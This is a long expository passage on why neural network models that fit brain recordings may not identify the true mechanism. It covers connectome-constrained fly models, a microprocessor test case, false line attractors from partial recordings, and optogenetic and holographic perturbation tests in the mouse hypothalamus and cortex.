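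Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that inhibit T4, prefer light and dark respectively. The wrong versions of the model consistently swapped these preferences and also reversed T4c's preferred direction. A researcher who knew only that T4c prefers upward motion could therefore discard those versions, and the remaining ones would correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 without anyone having to record those cells.

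The team also used artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits to study how well wiring predicts neural activity. They treated one network as the brain, gave a second network its connections but not their strengths, and trained the second on the same task. When each neuron had only 10% of the possible connections, the activity of corresponding neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. When the second network also had estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls somewhere between having only the connections and also having estimates of their strengths, because synapse counts give relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not across pairs.

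In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) analysed how recordings can supply information missing from a wiring diagram. They paired each "teacher" network with a "student" that had the same connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring from real flies, one from the circuit that controls a larva's movements and one from the circuit for an adult's sense of direction.

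A summary of the work on the seminar site World Wide (2024) reports that wiring and a task were often not enough to determine a network's activity, but that recording a small subset of neurons removed the ambiguity. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained (its dimensionality), not on the size of the network. If 10,000 neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, recording a few neurons can reveal the patterns, and the wiring then constrains how the other neurons combine them. A few recordings would not be enough if the activity contained 500 independent patterns. Without the wiring, the fitted model failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

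Researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first. In the fly model, T4c would be a good choice because its preferred direction constrains at least two other cell types. Recording a neuron that behaves the same way in every version of the model would be a poor way to narrow down the versions, but it would still test the assumptions they all share.

Recordings alone may not determine how a model's neurons connect, so claims about connections can depend on which biological constraints the model includes. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes fitting a cortical model with and without realistic limits on synaptic strengths. Both versions reproduced the recorded firing rates and selectivity about equally well. With the limits, excitatory cells in the upper layers connected more strongly if they preferred the same direction of motion. Without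 them, the strongest connections were between cells that preferred different orientations.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results come from students that obeyed the same equations as their teachers. The model of the fly's visual system leaves out real neurons' electrical synapses and their responses to chemicals that change their behaviour from one state to another. The signs of the connections may also be wrong. *Connectomes* points out that researchers often infer them from a predicted transmitter, and that errors in this step carry over into the simulated activity. The minimum number of recordings is therefore enough only if the equations are right. To test the equations, researchers need further recordings not used in the fitting, preferably from cells for which all versions of the model make the same prediction.

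## Why a good fit does not identify a mechanism

Two units are enough to show how an accurate model can compute its predictions differently from the circuit it imitates.

### Two circuits with the same response

Suppose a ganglion cell responds to any change in brightness, and equally to brightening and darkening. Write *s* for the change, with positive values for brightening. The cell's response is |*s*|, and either of these circuits could produce it:

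$$\text{A:}\quad r = \max(0, s) + \max(0, -s) \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad r = 2\max(0, s) - s$$

In circuit A, one unit responds to brightening, the other responds to darkening, and both excite the cell. In circuit B, the first unit also responds to brightening but excites the cell twice as strongly as in A. The second unit signals both brightening and darkening, as positive and negative values, and the cell subtracts its signal. When the change in brightness, *s*, is 3, circuit A gives 3 + 0 and circuit B gives 6 − 3. When *s* is −3, A gives 0 + 3 and B gives 0 − (−3). The two outputs are equal for every other value of *s* too, so no stimulus can distinguish the circuits by the cell's response, and a model of either form would predict that response perfectly.

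Silencing the second unit separates them, but only if the experimenter tests brightening.

| Change in brightness | A, intact | A, second unit silenced | B, intact | B, second unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who tested only darkening would see the response disappear in both circuits and might take this as proof of circuit A. Recording from the second unit would also distinguish the circuits, because brightening activates it in B but not in A.

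A and B are the two ends of a continuous range. For any *c* between 0 and 1,

$$(1+c)\max(0,s) + (1-c)\max(0,-s) - c\,s = |s|$$

so infinitely many circuits fit the cell equally well. This is underdetermination in its strongest form, since even unlimited recordings of the cell's responses would not help. Often the problem is milder, and the rival models would disagree about some stimulus that nobody has tried. The mouse V1 networks that scored almost equally but differed inside may be of this milder kind.

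### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody can look up the correct mechanism of a brain circuit, so *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers fully understand, the chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The study used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated the start-up of three video games as three behaviours.

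Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for some games but not for others. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and another game could easily need the same ones, so a neuroscientist who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misdescribing what it does.

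They then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the stages of a game differ in both screen brightness and what the chip is doing.

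Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another region's activity. It correctly found that the part of the chip that decodes instructions influences the part that holds status information. But in one game it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, influences the chip's other registers.

The microprocessor simulation that Jonas and Kording analyzed reproduces every transistor's state exactly, which no digital twin does for neurons. Even with this perfect model, their analyses did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

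The test is somewhat unfair to neuroscience, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A specific claim, such as "these transistors add two binary digits", would have been easy to test. Thinking of such a claim was harder, and the standard analyses gave little help.

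### Recognising a network by how well it fits

Neuroscientists sometimes argue that the brain shares the architecture of the network that best predicts its activity. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) describes two such arguments, which favor different architectures. Kar and colleagues argued that recurrent connections matter for object recognition, partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better. Nonaka and colleagues found that purely feedforward networks matched the brain better than networks with branches or shortcuts, and concluded that feedforward connections are important.

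Han and colleagues tested this kind of argument by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. They used six architectures: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "mixer", which combines information across patches of the image. For each target layer, they used linear regression to predict the responses of 3,000 units to 3,200 pictures from each candidate network. In nearly every case, the candidates included a network with the same architecture as the target, trained from a different random start. If the method worked, that network should have given the best fit.

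The target's own architecture usually had the higher median score, but for several layers of three of the targets, another architecture did. The most worrying mistake involved ResNet18, a convolutional network without recurrent connections. For some of its layers, the best match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network, so a researcher who relied on the score would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections.

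A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two networks by which pictures produce similar responses in each. It did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every target in this test, although some wrong architectures scored nearly as high. The correct architecture's lead was clearer when the comparison included every unit in the target layer instead of a sample of 3,000.

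Scientists usually want to know about a general design feature, such as whether the brain uses something like a transformer's attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared how well 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers fit target networks of both kinds, excluding the target's exact architecture from the candidates. Scores varied so much within each family that the families often overlapped. When the target was ResNet34, for example, regression scores for six of its layers did not differ significantly between the families.

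These conditions were unusually good, with no noise and far more recorded units than a typical experiment has. On real recordings from monkey areas V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, the scores of very different networks varied little, with standard deviations of only 0.016 to 0.023. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Even a network with the right architecture may therefore be unable to get a better regression score.

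The choice of pictures also mattered, with photographs separating the architectures better than the images of texture and noise that researchers often use to compare models of V1 and V2. This may be partly because the texture set had only 135 pictures, while each of the others had about 3,000. Han and colleagues also suggest designing stimuli around a specific difference between architectures. For instance, finding that distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing would rule out a network with only local connections.

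### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a target closer to a real brain, a simulation of how a zebrafish larva turns and swims to follow a moving scene. Its circuit is based on findings in real fish. The researchers recorded all 36 units whose activity they wanted to predict. Eight units in the early pretectum, a visual area, receive signals from the eyes and drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which drive four command neurons.

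A language model wrote and revised programs that predict the next millisecond of activity from the current activity, the visual input and whether the fish is swimming. Each search tried up to 500 programs and ranked them by their errors on three familiar patterns of motion. The researchers kept a fourth pattern for a final test.

They ran one search without any information about the wiring. For the other, they supplied a list of which early units connect to which late ones, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. The table shows the top-ranked program from each search and the median of the top 50. Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.14 is 14% of the full range.

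| Error | Best, no wiring | Best, with wiring | Median of top 50, no wiring | Median of top 50, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Activity, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

The connectivity error measures how much each unit's influence on every other unit differs from its influence in the true circuit. The researchers calculated it by nudging each unit in the program and measuring how much every unit changed a millisecond later.

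Without the wiring, the best program was almost perfect on familiar motion but failed on the new pattern. It also contained recurrent connections among the late units, which the true circuit lacks. These connections probably appeared because the late units' activity depends entirely on the early units and changes slowly. At rest, an early unit moves only 1% of the way towards its new level in each millisecond. As long as nobody disturbs the late units directly, a program can therefore predict a late unit's activity either from the early units that drive it or from the late units' activity a millisecond earlier.

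When the search was given the wiring, the connectivity error fell by a factor of 32. The search worked out which connections from early to late units excite, which inhibit, and how strong they are relative to one another. It did not discover that the recurrent connections were absent, because its instructions stated that the late units do not depend on their own past activity. The 32-fold improvement therefore reflects both what the search was given and what it worked out.

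Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by how well they predict new kinds of stimuli, and they treat success on such a test as a strong sign that a model has the right mechanism. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because better predictions on a new stimulus did not come with a much better circuit. Among the top 50 programs found without the wiring, the median error on new motion was about one-seventeenth of the top-ranked program's, but the median connectivity error was nearly as large as that program's.

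Part of that connectivity error may come from how the researchers measured it. They switched off the visual input and set all 36 units to the same level of activity, which probably never happens in the swimming fish. A model could be wrong about such states and still be right about every state in its training data. But silencing or stimulating a cell also puts the network in states it doesn't normally reach, so the error matters to anyone who wants to predict the result of such an experiment.

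In the connectome-constrained fly models, the wiring and a task did not determine some cells' preferred direction. The zebrafish search also had noise-free activity from every unit and the exact visual input, which is much more information than a real experiment would provide. When the researchers removed the visual input from the true circuit, its predictions became worse than assuming that activity does not change. A model with the right mechanism can predict worse than a trivial one if the data lack an important input.

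### Neurons that nobody recorded

Recordings in mammals leave out most of the neurons in a circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead to a mistake about memory.

A single neuron's activity fades within milliseconds, but a circuit can hold information for seconds. In a line attractor, neurons excite one another so that a pattern of activity sustains itself. If a pattern feeds a fraction $\lambda$ of its activity back to itself, it fades with a time constant of

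$$\frac{\tau}{1-\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant of one neuron. With $\tau$ = 10 milliseconds and $\lambda$ = 0.99, the memory lasts about a second. A feedforward chain instead passes activity from one group of neurons to the next, and no pattern sustains itself. A chain of 100 stages, each adding about 10 milliseconds, also holds information for about a second.

Qian and colleagues simulated both circuits as they kept a running total of an input. They then fitted a standard model with five internal variables to the activity of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both fits were excellent, and both indicated a line attractor. The usual evidence for a line attractor is one time constant much longer than the rest, and an earlier study of the hypothalamus had required the longest to be at least twice the next. In both fits the longest was more than 64 times the next, although the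 chain itself had no slow pattern.

A chain of five variables, each with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, can retain information for only about 50 milliseconds, so the model needed strong feedback to retain it for longer.

A simpler case, in which random noise drives the neurons, shows mathematically where the feedback comes from. If an experimenter records only the last 25 neurons of a very long chain, the first of these receives its input from unrecorded neurons. The fitted model gets the connections among the 25 right, but in effect it replaces the unrecorded neurons with a loop, in which the first recorded neuron excites itself with a strength close to 1.

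Several other fitting methods also produced false attractors, as did models with extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons. Choosing the smallest model that explains most of the activity makes the problem worse, because small models can produce slow activity only through feedback.

The method errs mainly by finding line attractors that aren't there, since it correctly recognised real ones even with 5% of the neurons. In circuits like these, failing to find a line attractor is therefore stronger evidence than finding one. Qian and colleagues show that a good fit to a small share of the neurons would look much the same if the circuit were a chain, though they do not show that any published attractor is false. They recommend disturbing the activity directly to find out.

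Recording more neurons should help, but perhaps slowly. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analysed a simple model of a circuit that switches between two stable states. When only a small share of the neurons is recorded, the error in the estimated dynamics behaves roughly as

$$\text{error} \propto \frac{T}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *T* is how slowly the circuit's internal variable changes and *N* is the number of recorded neurons. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons, and studying a process ten times slower with the same accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Dinc and colleagues conclude that predicting a population's activity over several seconds may require recordings from millions of neurons, whereas thousands can be enough to read out what it represents at one moment. The exact numbers depend on their model, but claims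 about slow dynamics clearly need more neurons than claims about selectivity.

### Different parameters, same activity

Even if we recorded every neuron, we would still have to infer the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. A synapse of strength 1 onto a cell with sensitivity 4 has the same effect as a synapse of strength 4 onto a cell with sensitivity 1, because both products are 4. Averaging the two solutions gives a strength and a sensitivity of 2.5 each, but their product is 6.25, so the average is not a solution.

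Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled the pyloric network, a circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm to move food through part of the stomach. Their model had three cells, and they ran it with over 20 million different combinations of parameters. Here too, versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

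Only one of the two brightness circuits is correct for a given cell, but several of the solutions here may be correct, each in a different animal. Prinz and colleagues suggest that parameters could vary considerably between animals without disrupting the rhythm. If so, a researcher who measured one parameter in ten animals might mistake real differences for measurement error, and a model built from average parameter values might not produce the rhythm.

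The simulations show that such variation is possible, but not that evolution or development produces it. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how much real ones vary. Their objection is reasonable, because an animal's genes and development may restrict the parameters in ways the model leaves out. But it does little to help someone infer the parameters from a recording of the rhythm alone.

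Researchers who can't determine a model's parameters can still look for predictions that all the good solutions share. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the same circuit with different parameters and similar rhythms. The researchers disturbed each model and found that the rhythm withstood changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own ion channels.

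### Results that come from the modelling choices

A model can also produce a brain-like result because of how its designers set it up. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a triangular grid. Several groups trained networks to keep track of their position from their own movements and found units with similar firing patterns. This seemed to explain why grid cells exist, because the researchers had trained the networks only to navigate.

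In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that the designers of networks that developed grids had trained them to do more than track position. They trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grids. Grids depended on particular design choices, especially the form in which the network had to report its position. They appeared when the target signals had a peak surrounded by a dip. These targets were meant to imitate the activity of the brain's place cells, but the researchers argued that place-cell activity does not have that shape.

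Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that their earlier theory had predicted which targets would produce grids. In their view, the failures confirmed the theory, and the result was not fragile.

Both sides can be right about the networks. The theory may correctly predict when grids appear, but it explains the brain's grid cells only if the brain trains them with signals of the required kind. Most of the networks navigated without grid cells, so "navigation with this kind of target produces grid cells" is more accurate than "navigation produces grid cells." Researchers can test the narrower claim further by looking for such signals in animals. Han and colleagues cite the grid-cell paper as evidence that neuroscientists underestimate how much a model's settings affect its resemblance to the brain.

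Researchers who report that a feature "emerged" in a fitted model should say how often it appeared across reasonable settings, including settings they tried and abandoned.

### Recovering hidden states without their dynamics

A model might seem much more trustworthy if its internal activity matched variables in the real system that were not used to fit it. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) tested whether such a match means that the model identifies the mechanism.

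In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described how a squid's nerve fibre produces a spike. Their equations contain three hidden variables, *n*, *m* and *h*, which control how easily potassium and sodium ions cross the membrane. Each variable moves towards a level set by the voltage:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

Here *x* is any of the three gating variables, $x_\infty$ is the level it approaches, and $\tau_x$ sets how quickly it gets there. The fastest is *m*, which helps sodium enter at the start of a spike.

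Zang and colleagues simulated these equations and trained models on the current and voltage alone. After training, they fitted a decoder to estimate *n*, *m* and *h* from each model's internal state and the voltage. They also checked whether the decoded variables changed at the right speed. They scored the values and their rates of change with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for estimates no better than always predicting the average.

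The most informative test used voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. The decoder recovered the value of *m* with an $R^2$ above 0.99. At the same points, the average $R^2$ for the rate of change of *m* was only 0.11 to 0.30, depending on model size. A decoder fitted to these models could therefore recover the value of *m* without revealing the law that governs how *m* changes.

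One reason is that *m* follows the voltage closely, so the voltage alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.976. The model's internal state did add information, removing about 67 to 77% of the remaining squared error. But reporting only the final score would credit the model with information the experimenter had supplied.

The other reason is that a small error in a fast variable means a large error in its speed. If $\hat x$ is the decoded value and *f* is the rate given by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the error in the decoded rate is

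$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} - f(x, V) = \left[\frac{d\hat x}{dt} - f(\hat x, V)\right] - \frac{\hat x - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

The bracket is how far the decoded variable departs from the true law at its own decoded value. The last term is the error in the value divided by the time constant. If the decoded value is too high by 0.01, that term is 0.002 per millisecond for a variable with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. For one with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, it is 0.1 per millisecond, or 50 times as large. The two terms can add or cancel, so models with nearly identical scores for the value can differ widely in the rate.

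The low scores don't seem to come from a faulty test. When Zang and colleagues applied the same procedure to the true variables rewritten in two other forms, the rates scored 0.995 and 0.970. The gap remained with larger decoders and also appeared in other architectures. The strongest predictor among those architectures scored 0.993 for the value of *m* and 0.406 for its rate. These results all come from simulations with one fixed set of parameters, so the gap could differ in size for recordings from real cells.

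The signals of units in the salamander retina network matched those of recorded interneurons, but this doesn't show that the network produces them the way the retina does.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many people who study artificial networks no longer interpret individual units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. If *a* is the layer's activity, $d_k$ is the pattern of activity that represents feature *k*, and $f_k$ is the strength of that feature, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

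$$\Big\|a - \sum_k f_k d_k\Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_k |f_k|$$

The first part penalises errors in reconstructing the activity. The second favours explanations that use few features, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Researchers fix each pattern $d_k$ at length 1 because otherwise training could shrink the second part by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller.

More than one list of features can describe the same activity, so applying the same method to the inside of a digital twin does not by itself show which features the brain computes. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes by adding one pattern for the colour and another for the shape, with all the patterns at right angles to one another, and the only pictures are of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The layer's activity can be described using the features "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two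 for each picture, or using "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with one for each picture.

Both lists contain four features and reconstruct the activity perfectly. For a red square, the first list uses two features of strength 1, for a total of 2, while the second uses one feature of strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Because training penalises total strength, it favours the second list, even though the layer built its activity by handling colour and shape separately. The penalty determined the result, much as the choice of target did for grid cells.

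Hu and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues showing that a network's activity can be broken down into sparse features in more than one way. They conclude that finding such features does not settle which mechanism the network uses. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders, but that the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. A subspace here is the set of activity patterns that a group of features can produce in combination. A claim that a layer contains information about colour and shape may therefore be more reliable than a claim that it contains a "red square" feature.

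The features found in a digital twin are uncertain for two reasons. The recordings don't determine the twin's internal activity, and that activity doesn't determine the list of features an autoencoder extracts. Retraining the autoencoder can reveal features that depend on its random start, but every run uses the same twin, so a researcher also has to refit the twin.

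## Testing a claim by silencing or stimulating neurons

Two circuits can respond identically to every stimulus and still behave differently when a researcher silences one of their units. To defend a claim about a mechanism, a researcher therefore eventually has to manipulate the neurons involved, using a tool that can reach them.

### How precisely each tool reaches its target

Muscimol, a drug that activates receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA, silences the neurons around the tip of an injection needle. *Auditory cortex controls sound-driven innate defense behaviour through corticofugal projections* reports that 100 to 150 nanolitres spread about a millimetre sideways in mice. Muscimol can therefore test a claim about a region but not one about a cell type, because it silences many kinds of neuron at once. The strychnine in the mouse retina experiment acted on one transmitter but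 reached the whole tissue.

Optogenetics lets researchers excite or silence one genetically defined type of neuron. They use a virus to give those neurons the gene for a light-sensitive channel, then shine light on the tissue. To silence a patch of cortex, they often excite its inhibitory neurons, which shut down the rest. Light works much faster than a drug, but it affects every cell of the chosen type that it reaches. This is a problem when a claim is about cells defined by their activity, such as "neurons whose firing persists", because nearby cells of the same genetic type may not share that activity.

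Holographic stimulation can stimulate such neighbours separately. A spatial light modulator splits an infrared laser beam into several small spots, and the experimenter places one on each chosen cell while imaging the population. In the hypothalamus experiment described below, the spots were 10 micrometres wide, and stray light could still excite neurons within about 15 micrometres of a target. The method stimulates only a few cells at a time and usually requires the animal's head to be fixed under a microscope.

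Silencing or stimulating only the intended neurons still affects other neurons connected to them. The review *Light Up the Brain* describes an experiment on the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a region that mice use to plan licking movements. Silencing the thalamus while a mouse waited to respond almost abolished spiking in ALM, and silencing ALM strongly reduced spiking in the thalamus. Silencing ALM therefore also disturbs the thalamus, so a change in behaviour alone will not show which region mattered.

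### Choosing a perturbation on which the models disagree

A researcher can simulate possible perturbations in the fitted model and in a rival model that fits the recordings equally well. The best perturbation to try in the animal is the one for which the two models' predictions differ most, relative to the expected variation between trials and animals. Before the experiment, the researcher should write down the predicted direction, size and timing of the effect, and which neurons are predicted not to respond.

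Suppose a group of neurons stays active for minutes after an event. In one model they sustain the activity among themselves, so any disturbance fades with a time constant of 100 seconds. In the other they copy a slow signal from elsewhere, and a disturbance to the neurons themselves fades with a time constant of 5 seconds. Let each pulse of light raise their activity by 1 unit, with *T* seconds between pulses. Just before the next pulse is due, the activity left over from *k* pulses is

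$$L_k = q + q^2 + \dots + q^k, \qquad q = e^{-T/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant. The table gives the result for three pulses.

| Time between pulses | Left over if self-sustained | Left over if copied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.88 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| 20 seconds | 2.04 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 200 seconds | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

An interval of 20 seconds distinguishes the models best. Measuring the activity immediately after a single pulse couldn't tell them apart, because both predict a jump of 1 unit.

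### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

Part of the mouse hypothalamus contains neurons with the oestrogen receptor gene *Esr1*. Stimulating them makes male mice attack, yet few of them fire specifically during attacks. To find out what the population does, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a dynamical model to calcium recordings from six mice. The model describes the population's activity by seven or eight hidden variables. It switches between several simple rules of the form

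$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + b$$

where *x* lists the hidden variables. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix *A* is the fraction of activity along one direction that survives a single time step, and the corresponding time constant is $1/|\ln \lambda|$ steps. At ten frames a second, an eigenvalue of 0.99 means a time constant of 10 seconds, and 0.999 means 100 seconds.

One direction was far slower than the rest, with a time constant of more than 50 seconds. Activity along it rose as a fight escalated, from 0.30 on a normalised scale during sniffing to 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. About 20% of the neurons contributed to it. Among the 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2$ = 0.77).

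The model therefore suggested that these neurons form an approximate line attractor, in which activity can settle at any of a range of levels and so represent how aggressive the animal is. But the neurons might instead have been copying a slow signal from another area. Qian and colleagues had also shown that a model fitted to recordings from a small share of the neurons in a feedforward chain can have a line attractor even though the chain has none. Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test required perturbing the neurons. They predicted that activity pushed off the line would quickly return to it, and that silencing the slow neurons would eliminate activity along it.

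*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested the first prediction with holographic stimulation. Head-fixed mice can't fight, so the team let them watch an aggressive mouse attack an intruder. In freely moving mice, they had found that about 70% of the neurons contributing to the slow direction were the same whether a mouse watched a fight or took part.

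After each head-fixed mouse had watched the fights, the team took 15 to 20 minutes to fit a model with two hidden variables, a slow one called $x_1$ and a fast one called $x_2$. With the other mice gone and the room dark, they then stimulated five neurons that contributed strongly to one variable and responded reliably to the laser, using repeated two-second bursts 20 seconds apart.

In eight mice, stimulating five $x_1$ neurons raised activity along the slow direction. The activity decayed only partly between bursts of stimulation, so it climbed with each burst. In seven mice, stimulating five $x_2$ neurons produced a response that faded before the next burst and did not build up. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither variable had no effect along either direction.

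The team also stimulated $x_1$ neurons to raise the slow activity, then stimulated $x_2$ neurons. The population's activity moved off the line, then returned to about the level it had reached after the first stimulation, as expected of a line attractor. If it had only one resting point, it would have returned to its level before the first stimulation.

The activity stopped rising after the third burst. If leakage with a time constant of 100 seconds had been the only limit, the activity would have kept rising, from 2.0 units towards 4.5 in the calculation above. Vinograd and colleagues interpret the plateau as the end of the line attractor.

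### What the stimulation shows about these neurons

The $x_2$ neurons are a good control because the team chose them from the same model and recorded them with the same indicator. If slow fading of the indicator had caused the build-up, both groups should have shown a build-up.

A neuron can also keep firing because of its own chemistry, without input from other neurons. Two results are evidence that this is not the full explanation. The build-up remained when the team excluded the stimulated neurons and everything within 50 micrometres of them. When the team stimulated 25 $x_1$ neurons one at a time, other $x_1$ neurons became more active and stayed more active between bursts.

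About 36% of the tested pairs of $x_1$ neurons had a stronger influence than the strongest found from any $x_1$ neuron to an $x_2$ neuron. This may include indirect influence through other cells, so these pairs don't necessarily share a synapse. The selectivity is less clear in the other direction. Stimulating single $x_2$ neurons led to a gradual rise in $x_1$ activity that the team calls non-significant, although one of its four reported comparisons has a *P* value of 0.03.

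Across the eight mice, the stronger the influence among $x_1$ neurons, the more slowly the activity had decayed after the mouse watched a fight ($r^2$ = 0.87). The influence did not predict how quickly the activity rose during a fight ($r^2$ = 0.01), so the rise may depend on input from elsewhere. Eight mice is a small sample for a correlation, but the result links the neurons' response to the laser with their activity under more natural conditions.

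The team used simulations to investigate what kind of connection could sustain activity for so long. Feedback of strength $\lambda$ again stretches the time constant to about $\tau/(1-\lambda)$, where $\tau$ is now the duration of a synapse's effect. With fast synapses that act for 0.1 seconds, a network time constant of 100 seconds requires $\lambda$ = 0.999, and a drop to 0.998 halves it. With signals that last 20 seconds, $\lambda$ = 0.8 is enough, and the same drop of 0.001 barely changes the time constant. Vinograd and colleagues therefore propose that the neurons communicate partly through slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides. Their stimulation experiment did not test this, but they cite separate work in which the dynamics depended on receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin.

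The results rule out the idea that these neurons merely copy a slow signal and that any disturbance to their own activity fades quickly. They don't show that the hypothalamus sustains the activity alone, because the stimulated neurons could excite another area that excites them in return, as ALM and the thalamus do. A long chain of neurons is also hard to exclude, since a burst entering it would produce activity that lasts for a while. But that activity should pass from one set of neurons to the next, which a researcher could check by comparing the cells active 5 and 15 seconds after a burst.

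The stimulation caused no obvious change in what the mice did, so the evidence that the slow activity represents aggressiveness is still its correlation with fighting and watching fights. The team also did not silence the $x_1$ neurons, so Nair and colleagues' second prediction remains open. The evidence does support the claim that when a few $x_1$ neurons fire together, other $x_1$ neurons remain more active for at least 20 seconds, and that this effect adds up over about three bursts.

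Related experiments with less selective tools support the general picture. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) briefly inhibited the same region in female mice. Activity then returned to the nearest resting point on the line, and a model fitted only to undisturbed periods predicted the path back. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* reports an earlier optogenetic test of a line attractor model in the habenula. The test covered 1,078 neurons but only two mice, and targeted a genetic cell type rather than neurons chosen from the model.

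### Predicting perturbations absent from the fitting data

If a fitted model has the right mechanism, it should predict the effect of silencing an area even if it was fitted only to data without silencing. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested this first on artificial circuits, where they knew the answer.

They built two circuits, each with two areas of 250 spiking neurons. In one, signals flow only from area A to area B. In the other, B also sends signals back to A. In both circuits, the two areas become active together on about half the trials, called hits, and stay quiet on the rest. Each neuron in one circuit also has almost the same average activity as its counterpart in the other, so recordings made without disturbing the circuits give little indication of which one produced them.

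The team fitted a generic recurrent network and a more realistic one to 1,000 trials from each circuit. In the realistic network, each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, inhibitory units connected only within their own area, and all units produced spikes. They then simulated light on area B and measured how much area A's activity differed from that in the true circuit. Lower numbers in the table mean a closer match.

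| Fitted network | One-way circuit, no light | One-way circuit, light | Two-way circuit, no light | Two-way circuit, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Realistic | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Realistic, but units can both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Realistic, but inhibition can cross areas | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Realistic, but without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

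The generic network fitted undisturbed trials slightly better than the realistic network did, but its predictions were much worse for trials with the light on. Its predicted change in the hit rate was wrong by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the realistic network. The uncertainties are wide for the networks that predicted poorly, but the team found the same reversal in recordings from mice.

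A likely reason is that the light silences area B by exciting its inhibitory neurons, and nothing in the generic network stops a unit that stands for one of these neurons from exciting area A directly. When the researchers simulated silencing B in this network, every trial became a hit. Undisturbed trials do not reveal the mistake because these units are never driven on their own. Sourmpis and colleagues conclude that making each neuron either excitatory or inhibitory and keeping inhibition local mattered most, while adding spikes did not clearly help.

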